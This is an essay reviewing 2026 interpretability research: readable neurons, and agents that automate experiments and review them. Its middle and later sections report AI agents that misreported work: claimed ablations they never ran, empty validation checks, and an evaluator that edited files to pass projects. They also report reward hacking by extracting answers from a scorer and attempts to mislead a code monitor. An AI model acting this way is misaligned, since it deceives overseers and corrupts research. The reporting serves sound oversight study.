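The essay's best evidence comes from retraining InceptionV1. Almost none of the neurons in the original network's last layer were easy to interpret. Cammarata trained new versions of the same size on the same data, but with architectural changes that engineers had since introduced to help deep layers learn. In these versions, 99% to 100% of the last layer's neurons were easy to interpret.

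Cammarata also trained versions of InceptionV1 across a 300-fold range of sizes. If superposition were the cause, the smallest networks should have mixed the most unrelated concepts. Instead, their neurons covered broader concepts. A small network might have one neuron for many kinds of car, while a larger one had separate neurons for specific cars. This is a good experiment because the two theories predict different results. But InceptionV1 is a small image network, and language models may have to fit in far more concepts.

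### From "iy" to "do it yourself"

For language models, the essay relies on preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an open model with 32 billion parameters. Cammarata counts the positive and negative sides of a neuron's activity separately and calls them poles. By this count, about 90% of poles have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% are not yet understood.

The figures from 2023 were much lower. OpenAI's study found that about 1.7% of GPT-2's neurons were interpretable by its most generous measure. In an Anthropic study of a small one-layer model, the median neuron scored 0 out of 14, which meant the human rater couldn't form any hypothesis about it.

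Cammarata attributes most of the remaining confusion to "recursive generalization", in which a neuron extends during training to things related to its original function, then to things related to those. One neuron began by detecting the letters "iy". Later it also responded to "diy", and eventually to the phrase "do it yourself", where those two letters never appear side by side. The letters and the phrase would seem unrelated to someone who saw only the finished neuron, but following its development could reveal the connection.

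If neurons are readable, researchers can study them directly and avoid the sometimes large errors that a sparse autoencoder introduces. Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, estimated that inserting one of the best autoencoders of the time into a language model usually made its predictions as poor as those of a model trained with less than a tenth of the computing power.

Cammarata wants researchers to look at neurons, follow their connections, and "run experiments at agentic scale" to test explanations. An agent that studies a network's neurons directly doesn't need to train an autoencoder first or check whether a strange result comes from the autoencoder rather than the network. Researchers should therefore learn more from each experiment, if most neurons are in fact readable.

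### Goodfire's measurements

Goodfire published more detailed evidence on November 10 in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), a study of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. This is a mixture-of-experts model, whose layers contain many separate groups of neurons, called experts. A router chooses a few experts for each token, which is a word or part of a word.

They first tested how many neurons the model needs at any moment. In each layer, they kept the strongest 320 of the 4,096 neurons in the chosen experts and set the other 92.2% to zero. The model's loss, a measure of how far off its predictions are, rose by 2.9%.

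Even small changes in loss can correspond to large changes in ability, so Bushnaq recommends converting them into the computing power needed to train an equally good model. Suppose, for example, that ten times as much training compute lowers the loss by 10%. A 2.9% rise would then be equivalent to losing nearly half the compute. The result still shows that strong activations account for most of the model's performance, but the weak ones also contribute.

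Tigges and colleagues then traced which earlier parts of the network drive each neuron and which later parts use its output. They grouped these connections into "modes", each a way the neuron takes part in a computation. Most neurons had a single mode or one mode with nearly all of the causal effect, but some were genuinely polysemantic.

Research agents ran experiments on the neurons and wrote short descriptions of them. Tigges and colleagues scored each description by giving it to a language-model judge, which had to use it in several ways.

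- The judge predicted whether the neuron would fire in a passage, and was right 95% of the time when the alternative was random text.
- The judge also predicted the neuron's activation for each token where the neuron is strongly active. Switching off a neuron damages the model's predictions, and putting in the judge's predicted activations repaired 73% of the damage that could be repaired.
- From the description alone, the judge wrote new text that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens.

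The 73% score is the most impressive of these results because it also measures how the neuron affects the model's output, while OpenAI's 2023 score only compared predicted and real activations. Testing on new texts is good evidence too, since a description that only summarized old examples would be unlikely to succeed on all of them.

The 95% is easier to achieve than it sounds, because random text rarely resembles the texts that activate a particular neuron. A description as vague as "American places" could separate passages about Colorado from random ones. A judge with the same error rate could also pick out mostly wrong passages when searching ordinary text. If a neuron fires in one passage out of 1,000 and the judge is wrong about 5% of passages of either kind, then for each passage in which the neuron fires, the judge would also pick out about 50 in which it doesn't.

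Describing every neuron in a large model would probably be affordable. Google's Gemma 3 27B has about 1.3 million neurons. At the $0.39 to $1.70 per feature that Parkhamchuk and Payne paid for their agent, describing all of them once would cost between $500,000 and $2.3 million. At Marin-Llobet and Ferrando's estimate of 12 cents per feature, it would cost about $160,000. Goodfire's method also traces circuits, so it may cost more.

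### Larger models use more neurons

The measurements of how many neurons are needed all come from one model. On November 28, *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) reported a similar test on 23 open models with 270 million to 35 billion parameters. The study set the acceptable rise in loss at Goodfire's 2.9% and measured how many neurons each model had to keep per token.

Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons. In the Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the total number of neurons grew 36-fold, so the number needed rose about 20-fold. The table covers the four families of dense models, which have no experts or router.

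| Family | Parameters | Growth in parameters | Neurons needed per token | Growth in neurons needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 100-fold | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5-fold |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 23-fold | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1-fold |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 7-fold | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3-fold |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 4-fold | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4-fold |

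For estimating effort, the number of neurons needed matters more than their share of the model. Explaining one prediction of the largest Gemma 3 model means considering up to 286,000 neurons, even though the model could do without another million. The table also shows an encouraging trend: in every family, the number of neurons needed grew more slowly than the number of parameters.

The same study casts doubt on how sparse Goodfire's model is. The model has a shared expert, active for every token, that Tigges and colleagues left untouched. Once inneratom-ai counted that expert, the model kept about 18% of its active neurons rather than 7.8%. When inneratom-ai ranked all the neurons together, the model needed 12% to stay within the same loss.

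Routing tokens to experts may also make neurons look more selective than they are. If the router sends similar tokens to the same expert, the tokens are already partly sorted when they reach that expert's neurons. In two mixture-of-experts models, inneratom-ai grouped the tokens with a standard clustering method instead of the router, and neurons looked almost as selective as they did with the router's groups. Nobody has run this check on Goodfire's model. The effect may be smaller there because the choice of expert depends much less on the token.

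Despite its title, the study doesn't refute Cammarata's figure of 90%, because it measures how many neurons a model uses, not whether each neuron has a single function. inneratom-ai plans to test the 90% figure separately.

### Is it more than a hunch?

The essay's reception was mixed. Chris Potts of Stanford University called it little more than a hunch and said it doesn't make the underlying problems easier, according to the same news summary, *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post*. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that works on the theory of AI safety, wrote that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of top models. Hilton also thinks the essay gives the public an unrealistic picture of the field.

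Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, found the work interesting but didn't think it significantly changed the big picture. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher* (2026) reports Nanda's objection that the essay stretches the word "readable" too far. Nanda's team had given up on ambitious reverse-engineering a year earlier. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), Nanda and seven colleagues explained that they would work directly on practical safety problems instead. The team no longer relied on a full account of the network, which may be one reason more readable neurons didn't change Nanda's view much.

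According to the news summary, Cammarata accepted some of this, replying that the findings are not a full solution, that some readers have taken them too far, and that it is still unclear how much combinations of neurons matter.

Potts's complaint about a hunch was fair in October, when the figures for language models came from preliminary audits. It is weaker now that Goodfire has published its measurements and a separate group, working in a program at Anthropic, has found supporting evidence. Their paper, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), reports that a neuron adds two unrelated concepts to a model's output at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled.

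Outside evidence is especially valuable here because Goodfire has a commercial interest in the result. It sells a research agent, and The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman's Eye* reports that OpenAI talked with the company about acquiring it or forming a partnership. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, was particularly interested in Cammarata's work.

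Another criticism is that the results may depend on which texts Goodfire used. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) argues that a good theory should predict what a model does in unfamiliar situations, where unexpected and harmful behavior is most likely. It suggests testing Goodfire's descriptions on gibberish, malicious prompts, and invented patterns that a model has to learn from the prompt. It also suggests, as a simple minimum standard, that an explanation should tell people more about the model's behavior than they could learn from reading the prompt. Goodfire's scores don't show whether its descriptions meet this standard.

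### From 1.7% to 90%

The reported share of readable neurons rose about fiftyfold between 2023 and 2026, but the two figures come from different networks, tools and definitions, so the rise can't be attributed to any one of them. Researchers could separate some of the causes by applying today's methods to GPT-2 and the 2023 method to Qwen3-32B. If today's methods made most of GPT-2's neurons readable, that would point to the tools or definitions as the cause, whereas if the neurons stayed unreadable, it would point to the newer network.

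The retraining of InceptionV1 comes closest to testing whether newer networks are easier to understand. Cammarata reports that the original architecture still produces messy deep layers when trained today, while the updated architecture produces readable ones. The tools were presumably the same for both, so the architecture probably accounts for most of the difference in that network.

In the effort formula, this lowers W, the number of findings people need. Engineers made that change for reasons unrelated to interpretability, so a forecaster who credited it to interpretability researchers would overestimate how much each person-year achieves. The next change in architecture could just as easily make networks harder to read. Biologists have no equivalent, since nobody can redesign the human brain to make it easier to study.

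One neuron described in the essay responds to the Titanic, but an automated tool also listed several unrelated jobs for it. In many of those cases, the neuron was predicting that the next word would be "boat". The tool's analysis didn't show this because it used only the text before each activation. Fixing a fault like this in a tool makes every later experiment more productive. Effort-based comparisons handle this kind of gain best, because biology also advanced through better instruments, and forecasters can look up how much those helped.

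Cammarata acknowledges that the 90% figure depends on how one counts weak activations and on what qualifies as "one thing". For example, the neuron for Donald Trump also responds weakly to MAGA hats and to people connected with him. When Cammarata looked more closely at strong activations in small samples, about 97% of neurons were free of arbitrary mixtures. A strict rater could get a lower figure by counting "diy" and "do it yourself" as two things.

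People are also good at finding connections after the fact. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) describes a 2009 study in which neuroscientists showed photographs of people to a dead salmon in a brain scanner. Standard analyses found areas of its brain that seemed to respond to the people's emotions, because the researchers had deliberately not corrected for the large number of tests. Méloux and colleagues warn that common interpretability methods likewise produce plausible explanations for networks with random weights. A rater who is free to call two patterns "related" could make a similar mistake. One check would be to give raters random pairs of patterns and count how often they call them related.

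Any part of the rise that comes from a looser definition saves no time. If only half of the 90% met the 2023 criteria, a forecaster who used the 90% figure would be assuming twice the real yield.

Tigges and colleagues now ask mainly what a neuron does in the computation, rather than whether the texts that activate it have the same topic. Shone and Dunlap give an example from Llama 3.1 8B, in which one neuron makes the word "John" more likely both after a question about the password-cracking program John the Ripper and after one about the author of the fourth Gospel. The neuron responds to unrelated topics, computer security and the Bible, but has the same effect on the output in both cases.

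This is a better question because it concerns what a neuron causes, but it also makes a single answer more likely. Whenever a neuron fires, it adds the same fixed vector to the network's running state, scaled up or down and sometimes reversed, so its output varies much less than its inputs. The new figures therefore can't extend the old series. In a comparison with biology, W now counts different things, so a forecaster would have to restart the estimate rather than update it.

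By 2023, OpenAI had labeled every neuron in GPT-2, but nearly all the labels were poor. Having agents produce ten times as many explanations by the same method would have left the share of readable neurons at about 1.7%.

Agents can help in a different way, by running follow-up experiments on each neuron that people would never have time for. Goodfire's descriptions may depend on these experiments. Showing that they do would require comparing the agents' descriptions with one-shot explanations of the same neurons, written by the same language model and scored the same way. When Haklay and colleagues compared the two approaches on attention heads and other components, using an older model, the agent had no clear advantage.

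Cammarata's most important contribution was also to rethink old examples, some of them from 2019, after "many months studying neurons and circuits". Agents may have done some of the experiments behind this, but more experiments alone would not have led anyone to doubt superposition. So agents mostly raise r, the number of experiments per year, and there is little evidence yet that they caused the rise in yield. Adding more agents would therefore probably not produce another jump like the one from 1.7% to 90%.

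### Labels and behavior

Hilton's estimate of 0.01% and Cammarata's of 90% don't necessarily contradict each other, because Hilton's is about how much of a model's workings people understand and Cammarata's is about how many neurons have one main job. Researchers can't calculate Hilton's figure precisely, since there is no agreed way to measure it, but it could be very low even if every neuron had an accurate label.

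One reason is the number of neurons involved. If 3% of the 286,000 neurons that the largest Gemma 3 model needs for a token are not understood, about 8,600 unexplained neurons take part in a single prediction. The other 277,000 have labels, but a list that long isn't a usable explanation. Someone still has to find out which of them matter for the behavior being studied and how they affect one another. Biologists faced a similar task once they had complete wiring maps of the fly.

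Imperfect descriptions also become less useful when combined. A description that recovers 73% of one neuron's effect is fairly good, but if a behavior depends on a chain of five neurons and the losses multiply, five such descriptions together recover only about 21%. Real errors may partly cancel out or accumulate faster than this. Measuring how they combine would be a useful next step for Goodfire.

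Shone and Dunlap usually had to change many neurons before a model got a fact wrong, so no single neuron stores the fact, and explaining how the model recalls it takes much more than one neuron's label. But the neurons involved generally represented concepts related to the fact, so readable labels give researchers a good place to start.

*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* tests whether neurons are useful in practice. A Claude agent or a simple similarity search chose neurons based on their descriptions, the texts that activate them, and their effects on the output. The chosen neurons detected harmful text better than a keyword search, though usually less well than classifiers trained on labeled examples. Steering models with these neurons worked about as well as using trained methods, and the neurons also helped an auditor find hidden behaviors in models with extra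 training.

Studying neurons also helped Shone and Dunlap test methods for making a model forget dangerous cybersecurity knowledge. Most of the methods seem to hide the knowledge rather than remove it. This finding comes closer to explaining a behavior than any neuron label does, because it shows that the knowledge may still be in the model and suggests how the methods hide it.

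## Who checks the agents' findings, and how much labor does that take?

Chenhao Tan, a computer scientist at the University of Chicago, says that by 2025 the bottleneck in automated interpretability had shifted from running experiments to "reviewing and trusting" the agents that run them. He thinks automation won't advance the field unless researchers can also automate some of the evaluation.

### An agent that repeats the experiments

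Tan's group built an agent, MechEvalAgent, for this purpose. In *The Story is Not the Science*, Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues (2026) tested it on 30 interpretability projects. Ten were published projects by human researchers, and research agents had produced the other 20. Of those 20, ten repeated published studies and ten addressed open questions, such as how a model recognizes sarcasm.

Peer reviewers usually judge the paper alone. MechEvalAgent also receives the code and data, and it answers a checklist of yes-or-no questions about three qualities:

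- Coherence: the conclusions match the recorded results, and the code does what the plan describes.
- Reproducibility: the code runs, and a fresh copy of the agent gets the same results from the plan and code without seeing the final report.
- Generalizability: the finding also holds for a new model or new data. The agent has up to three attempts to find a suitable test.

Three experts, one per project, went through the same checklists and agreed with the agent more than 80% of the time. They found 87 failures. The agent found 67 of those and another 51 that the experts had missed.

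These counts also allow a rough estimate of how many failures nobody found. The agent caught 77% of the experts' failures. If it caught 77% of all failures, its total of 118 implies about 153 overall, about 15 of which neither the agent nor the experts found. The real number is probably higher, because failures that are hard for experts to notice may also be hard for the agent. The estimate also assumes that the 51 failures only the agent reported were real. The experts rated its assessments above 4.7 out of 5, but they co-wrote the study.

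Running the code made a large difference. Bai and colleagues also tested an evaluator that read only the final report and one that could read the code but not run it. Both agreed with the experts only about 45% of the time, no better than flipping a coin for each question.

### Missing ablations and empty checks

Some failures would be nearly impossible to notice from an agent's report. Tan describes agents that claimed to have run ablation studies when the code contained none. In a project on a task like the sentence about Mary and John, the agent wrote a "validation" step that only checked whether each component of its circuit was on its starting list of components. The step never ran the network, so any circuit made from that list would have passed.

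Other reports contradicted their own data. One agent concluded that its results strongly supported the published Mary and John circuit, but the circuit it found retained −4.2% of the model's performance, which is worse than retaining none. Bai and colleagues suspect that the agent remembered the published answer. In a project on unanswerable questions, switching off the supposed circuit had only 0.73 times the effect of switching off random components.

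In a subtler case, on the acronym task, the agent reported a correlation of 0.66 without mentioning that it had used only the first 20 examples. MechEvalAgent used all of them and got 0.72. The shortcut made the agent's result look slightly worse, so the agent probably wasn't trying to deceive, but a reader of its report couldn't have known that the number was wrong.

People still caught things the agent missed. In a project on multilingual instructions, an expert noticed that a reported effect of 0.13 came from a single translation task, not from the average over all tasks.

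Early versions of the evaluator sometimes edited a project's files to justify a passing grade, although their instructions forbade this. Bai and colleagues then restricted the evaluator's access to the files. Tan says the group doesn't know how to evaluate the evaluator, and another agent added to check it would need evaluating too.

More than 90% of the 30 projects failed at least one reproducibility check, and 80% failed at least one coherence check. At most two projects passed every reproducibility check, so at least eight of the ten published human projects must have failed one. Many of these failures were ordinary problems such as missing packages or files, so a project can fail the checklist even if its main finding is correct.

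### The review bill for a thousand reports

If agents deliver 1,000 reports and an expert needs 30 minutes to check each one, the review takes 500 hours, or a quarter of a person-year. Thirty minutes is optimistic, since the experts in Bai and colleagues' study needed 2.2 hours on average to rerun the experiments and complete the checklists. At that rate, the review would take 2,200 hours, more than a person-year. MechEvalAgent usually checked an agent's project in less than 30 minutes, and many copies of it can run at once.

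Now suppose an automatic check rejects 90% of the reports before an expert sees them. The expert then needs 50 hours to review the remaining 100 reports at 30 minutes each. How useful the check is depends on which reports it rejects. The table assumes that 100 of the original 1,000 reports are correct and that the expert never makes a mistake. All the numbers are invented.

| Automatic check | Correct reports kept | Wrong reports kept | Expert hours | Expert hours per correct finding |
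|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 900 | 500 | 5 |
| Rejects at random | 10 | 90 | 50 | 5 |
| Weak | 40 | 60 | 50 | 1.25 |
| Good | 80 | 20 | 50 | 0.6 |

If a check rejects 90% of reports at random, the expert spends 90% less time reviewing but just as much time per finding. A high rejection rate therefore doesn't show whether a check works. Rejecting every project that fails a reproducibility check would remove more than 90% of the projects in Bai and colleagues' sample, including most of the published ones.

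The good check loses 20 correct findings. That may not matter much if it loses them more or less at random, because agents can write more reports. With 1,250 reports instead of 1,000, the expert would end up with 100 correct findings after about 63 hours. But if the check always rejects a certain kind of finding, such as one that doesn't resemble anything in the literature, more reports won't recover those findings.

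Measuring how many correct reports a check rejects also takes expert time. The good check rejects 900 reports, of which 20 are correct. An expert who rereads 100 of the rejected reports will find about two correct ones, barely enough for a rough estimate, and the rereading will double the review time from 50 hours to 100.

Skipping the expert's review would save all of the expert's time, but 20 of the 100 accepted findings would be wrong. Other agents might build on them, and one wrong label can undermine every explanation of a circuit that includes it.

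Automatic checks also cost money. *PaperBench* (2025), which tests how well agents replicate AI research, used an automatic judge that cost about $66 per submission with o3-mini, an OpenAI model from early 2025. That would pay for about 26 minutes of a researcher's time at $150 an hour. The judge was still much cheaper than an expert, because a person needs far longer than 26 minutes to grade a replication of an entire paper.

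### Training against the reviewer

The table treats the quality of a check as fixed. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, argue that this quality will get worse if developers train agents on human approval. Training removes the mistakes that reviewers notice, so most of the remaining mistakes are ones they miss.

Suppose an agent's reports contain 50 obvious errors, of which a reviewer catches 90%, and 50 subtle ones, of which the reviewer catches 10%. The reviewer catches 50 errors and misses 50. Training then removes 40 of the obvious errors and none of the subtle ones. Now the reviewer catches 14 errors and misses 46. The number of errors the reviewer catches has fallen by 72%, but the number that get through has fallen by only 8%.

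Agents may also make mistakes that no person would think to look for. Bowkis and colleagues imagine an agent that tests whether a model is scheming (pursuing a hidden goal) and names the test file "scheming_test.py". The name could reveal the test to the model, and a reviewer who checks the statistics might never look at the file name.

Copies of the same model may also share mistaken assumptions, and Bowkis and colleagues point out that these are harder to spot in a large body of agent research. Someone who reviews each report separately could approve all of them and still overestimate how strongly they support a conclusion together.

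These arguments are mostly about safety assessments of future models, and Bowkis and colleagues support them with reasoning rather than measurements. They also limit the argument to tasks on which human judgment is systematically wrong. An interpretability claim that predicts the result of an intervention doesn't depend on a reviewer's approval in the same way, since anyone can test the claim by running the intervention.

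### Problems with a score

Some research problems have a numerical score that a computer can calculate, so agents can try hundreds of ideas without a person reading any of them. Two 2026 Anthropic studies show how well this can work.

Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, gave agents the problem of training a strong model using only a weaker model's judgments. The problem is a small version of one that people may face when they supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. The score is the share of the performance gap that a method recovers:

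gap recovered = (student − teacher) / (ceiling − teacher)

Here the ceiling is the strong model's performance when it trains on correct answers. If the weak teacher is right 60% of the time and the ceiling is 80%, a student that reaches 75% has recovered 0.75 of the gap.

Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods and recovered 0.23. Nine agents running on Claude Opus 4.6 recovered 0.97 within five days. They worked for 800 hours in total and cost about $18,000, or $22 an hour. One of their better methods, which recovered 0.93, was to look inside the strong model for a direction that tracks whether a statement is true.

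The comparison favors the agents. They worked about seven times as many hours as two people would in seven eight-hour days, and they could invent new methods. They could also submit answers for scoring an unlimited number of times, so they were partly optimizing for the test data. But even a much smaller gain would have been impressive for the price.

The methods transferred less well to new settings. Wen and colleagues tried two of them on mathematics and programming problems. One worked on both, but the other failed on programming. When they applied another of the top methods to Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production system, it improved the result by half a point, which could have been chance. They suspect they didn't adapt the method well enough.

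The agents also found ways to raise the score without solving the problem. On mathematics problems, one noticed that the most common answer was usually right, so it didn't need the weak teacher. Agents extracted correct answers from the scoring program by changing one prediction at a time and checking whether the score rose. On programming problems, they simply ran the code. None of the researchers had predicted these tricks, and the agents found new ones after the researchers blocked some.

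Chen, Wen and Kirchner used stronger protections in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*. They gave agents ten faults to reduce in small models, including deception and flattery. For each fault, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked for up to 48 hours. The agents could see their scores on several benchmarks but not the test questions, and the researchers kept another benchmark secret. A monitor read each method's code before training began.

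For all ten faults, the highest-ranked method beat the untrained model on the secret benchmark. The gains also held on models up to 4.7 times larger. These results are much stronger evidence of transfer than the earlier study's, and they suggest that keeping some tests secret is worthwhile.

Chen and colleagues also asked 28 experienced safety researchers to propose methods, giving each up to eight hours. The researchers covered seven of the faults, and the agents' best method beat the best human proposal on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. An agent cost about $4 an hour in model fees, compared with $150 for a researcher. But the researchers couldn't see how their ideas scored and improve them, while the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 attempts. The best result from a large search usually overstates how well the method works, as it does in drug discovery.

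A monitor flagged 39 of the 1,601 methods, or 2.4%, as cheating. In 26 cases, the agent retrained the same model to try to get a better score by chance. In eight, it tried to mislead the monitor that approved the code. Only one flagged method reached the top three for its fault, and none became a reported result.

Even without cheating, a method could pass while weakening the model's general abilities, which it was supposed to preserve, because the tests of those abilities were too small to detect a drop of less than about 11 to 13 percentage points. All ten winning methods passed, though each made the model worse at following instructions, five of them by 9.5 to 12 points. Any one of these drops could be chance, but chance is unlikely to explain all ten.

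Spending 30 minutes on each of the 1,601 methods would have taken an expert about 800 hours. The scores made most of this review unnecessary. People worked on the benchmarks instead, reading about 25 questions and 25 model answers for each benchmark they considered. Wen and colleagues expect this shift to continue and the design of good evaluations to become the bottleneck. They also report spending far less time understanding and verifying the agents' ideas than they would have spent coming up with them.

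### Six days on an open question

Most interpretability questions don't come with a score. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) introduces a way to test agents on such questions, called a shadow evaluation. An agent receives the main question of a good research paper that isn't public yet, and the researchers who wrote the paper grade the agent's answer. The agent can't have read the solution, and the graders have thought about the question for months.

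They used two papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. One is about whether a language model's personality consists of separate traits that researchers can adjust by changing its weights. The other is about how to detect when a model that works with tables of data has become less accurate, using its internal activity if that helps. Both topics involve a model's internals, so they are closer to interpretability than most tests of research agents.

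An agent running on Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 in model credits and extra computing power for each question. The authors scored the two resulting papers 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections.

The agents handled the technical work well. They reviewed the literature, repaired broken computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments, and the authors judged the agents' first hypotheses reasonable. But the agents struggled when their early experiments failed. The agent studying personality had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. The other agent tried six approaches, rejected all of them on weak evidence within 14 hours, and wrote a paper arguing that no internal signal would help. Viet Nguyen, one of the graders, called this "a kind of 'proof by example' fallacy."

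Both agents finished with more than half of their model credits unspent, although they could check the balance at any time and their own reviewer was still rejecting the paper. More throughput would not have helped them much.

That reviewer was another AI agent, which saw only the finished paper. In fifteen rounds, it never recommended acceptance, and it found many of the same flaws as the human graders. But it mixed serious flaws with minor ones, and its usual verdict was a "weak reject", whereas the experts saw no chance of acceptance. The research agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims. They also gave too much weight to a more lenient outside tool that had rated their early drafts favorably.

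An AI reviewer that correctly rejects bad papers could be the automatic check that agents need, but testing it would require some good papers too. Kirgis and colleagues point out that both papers it reviewed were bad, so a reviewer that rejects everything would have done just as well.

The agents also reported their results more honestly than those in the study of MechEvalAgent. Kirgis and colleagues found no faked or hidden results in either final paper. Agents working on subtasks misreported results five times, but the main agent, which was told to check their work, caught every case. A reviewer who looked only for fabrication would still have passed both papers.

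These results call for caution because two papers are a tiny sample. The graders also knew that an AI had written the papers, and they had already answered the questions in their own way. Some members of the core team are known, as they acknowledge, for doubting that AI will soon improve itself without human help. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one experiment with GPT-5.6 Sol and saw most of the same failures, except that this agent spent its $3,000 in just over two days.

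Stronger models have come out since July 2026, but the weakness seems to have persisted. In METR's November tests, models failed to design useful evaluations and were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, according to Newsroom America.

Reviewing open-ended work also takes much longer. Kirgis and colleagues could study only two papers because each review took days of an expert's time. If a review takes two working days, reviewing 1,000 reports would take 16,000 expert hours, or eight person-years. That is 32 times the labor in the example with 30 minutes per report.

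One expert may not be enough to check an agent's findings. NeurIPS twice sent the same papers to two separate committees. The committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and roughly half of the accepted papers would have been rejected if the review had been rerun.

AI reviewers disagree as well. *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (2026) describes five papers written by agents that also chose the research questions. Gemini 4 Argon judged all five good enough for a workshop, a smaller meeting with lower standards than a main conference, and gave them an average of 5.4 out of 10. Muse Wonder gave them an average of 4.1, and two of its ten reviews recommended rejection. Both rated the papers much higher for correctness than for novelty or generality. AI reviewers may therefore be useful for describing a paper's strengths and weaknesses before anyone can trust them to decide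 which papers to keep.

### Will agents automate interpretability research by 2030?

*Prospects for Alignment Automation*, a 2025 essay by Jacob Pfau and Geoffrey Irving, gives a 66% probability that agents will become able to do open-ended interpretability research between 2027 and 2030, including inventing new approaches.

Pfau and Irving's forecast starts from METR's measure of the length of tasks that models can complete. They expect this length to double every 100 to 250 days, and they expect open-ended interpretability research to require tasks of 40 to 1,000 hours. They say that converting researchers' time into task length is very uncertain, partly because only the longest chain of dependent steps should count.

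So far, progress has been near the fast end of their range, with Faisal reporting a doubling time of about 3.6 months. Recent models can already manage a working week, the lower end of the 40 to 1,000 hours. Reaching 1,000 hours takes 4.6 more doublings.

METR's tests may be easier than real research, and Naam estimated a 33-fold gap by comparing them with OpenAI's internal figures. The table shows when models would reach each task length, counting from November 2026, with and without a correction for this gap.

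| Assumptions | 40 hours | 1,000 hours |
|---|---|---|
| METR's figure, doubling every 3.6 months | Late 2026 | Spring 2028 |
| METR's figure, doubling every 250 days | Late 2026 | Early 2030 |
| 33 times shorter, doubling every 3.6 months | Spring 2028 | Autumn 2029 |
| 33 times shorter, doubling every 250 days | Spring 2030 | Summer 2033 |

Errors in most of these assumptions wouldn't change the forecast much, because exponential growth makes up for even large ones fairly quickly. ErnestScribbler thinks METR's figures could be off by a factor of 2.3, which would move the dates by only about four months at the current pace.

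The dates are less of a problem than the assumption that an agent able to do a long task can do research of the same length. The agents in the shadow evaluations had time and money left when they gave up on their best ideas. If agents mainly lack judgment about what to try next, METR's figure could reach 1,000 hours without agents being able to do research of that length.

Pfau and Irving think developers could train agents on an automatic score, so they don't expect the agents to need a human's judgment of what makes good research. In their proposal, one agent invents an interpretability method and applies it to a model. With and without the method's results, a second agent then answers new questions about how the model behaves, such as which training examples would improve it most. The method scores well if it makes the second agent more accurate or saves it computing power. The answers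 are slow to find but possible to check by brute force, and Pfau and Irving think that about 25 kinds of question would be enough.

Anthropic's two studies support part of this argument, since agents made rapid progress and needed little human review where a good score existed. The studies also show how hard it is to write a score that agents can't exploit. Pfau and Irving rule out using a language model as the judge, because agents would learn its biases instead of explaining the network. Many of the scores that interpretability agents use today depend on a language model judge.

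The proposal also needs questions that are easier to answer by looking inside a model than by prompting it, and these may be hard to find. In AuditBench, the best tools used only the model's inputs and outputs. If that is typical, agents trained on the score might get better at prompting but learn little about networks.

If agents succeed at raising the score, Pfau and Irving estimate a 15% chance that methods unrelated to interpretability would win, and a 25% chance that the result would be a collection of trained tools that predict well but give people no systematic insight. They assign 40% to outcomes in which agents find structures that explain much or all of the network, and the remaining 20% to outcomes they don't describe.

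The forecast could therefore come true while people still don't understand the networks. So far, agents have automated the parts of interpretability that can be scored, and there is little evidence that they can do the open-ended parts. Even if agents discover how a network works, Pfau and Irving expect that researchers might need more than a year to absorb the findings and build on them. Their forecast doesn't include that time.
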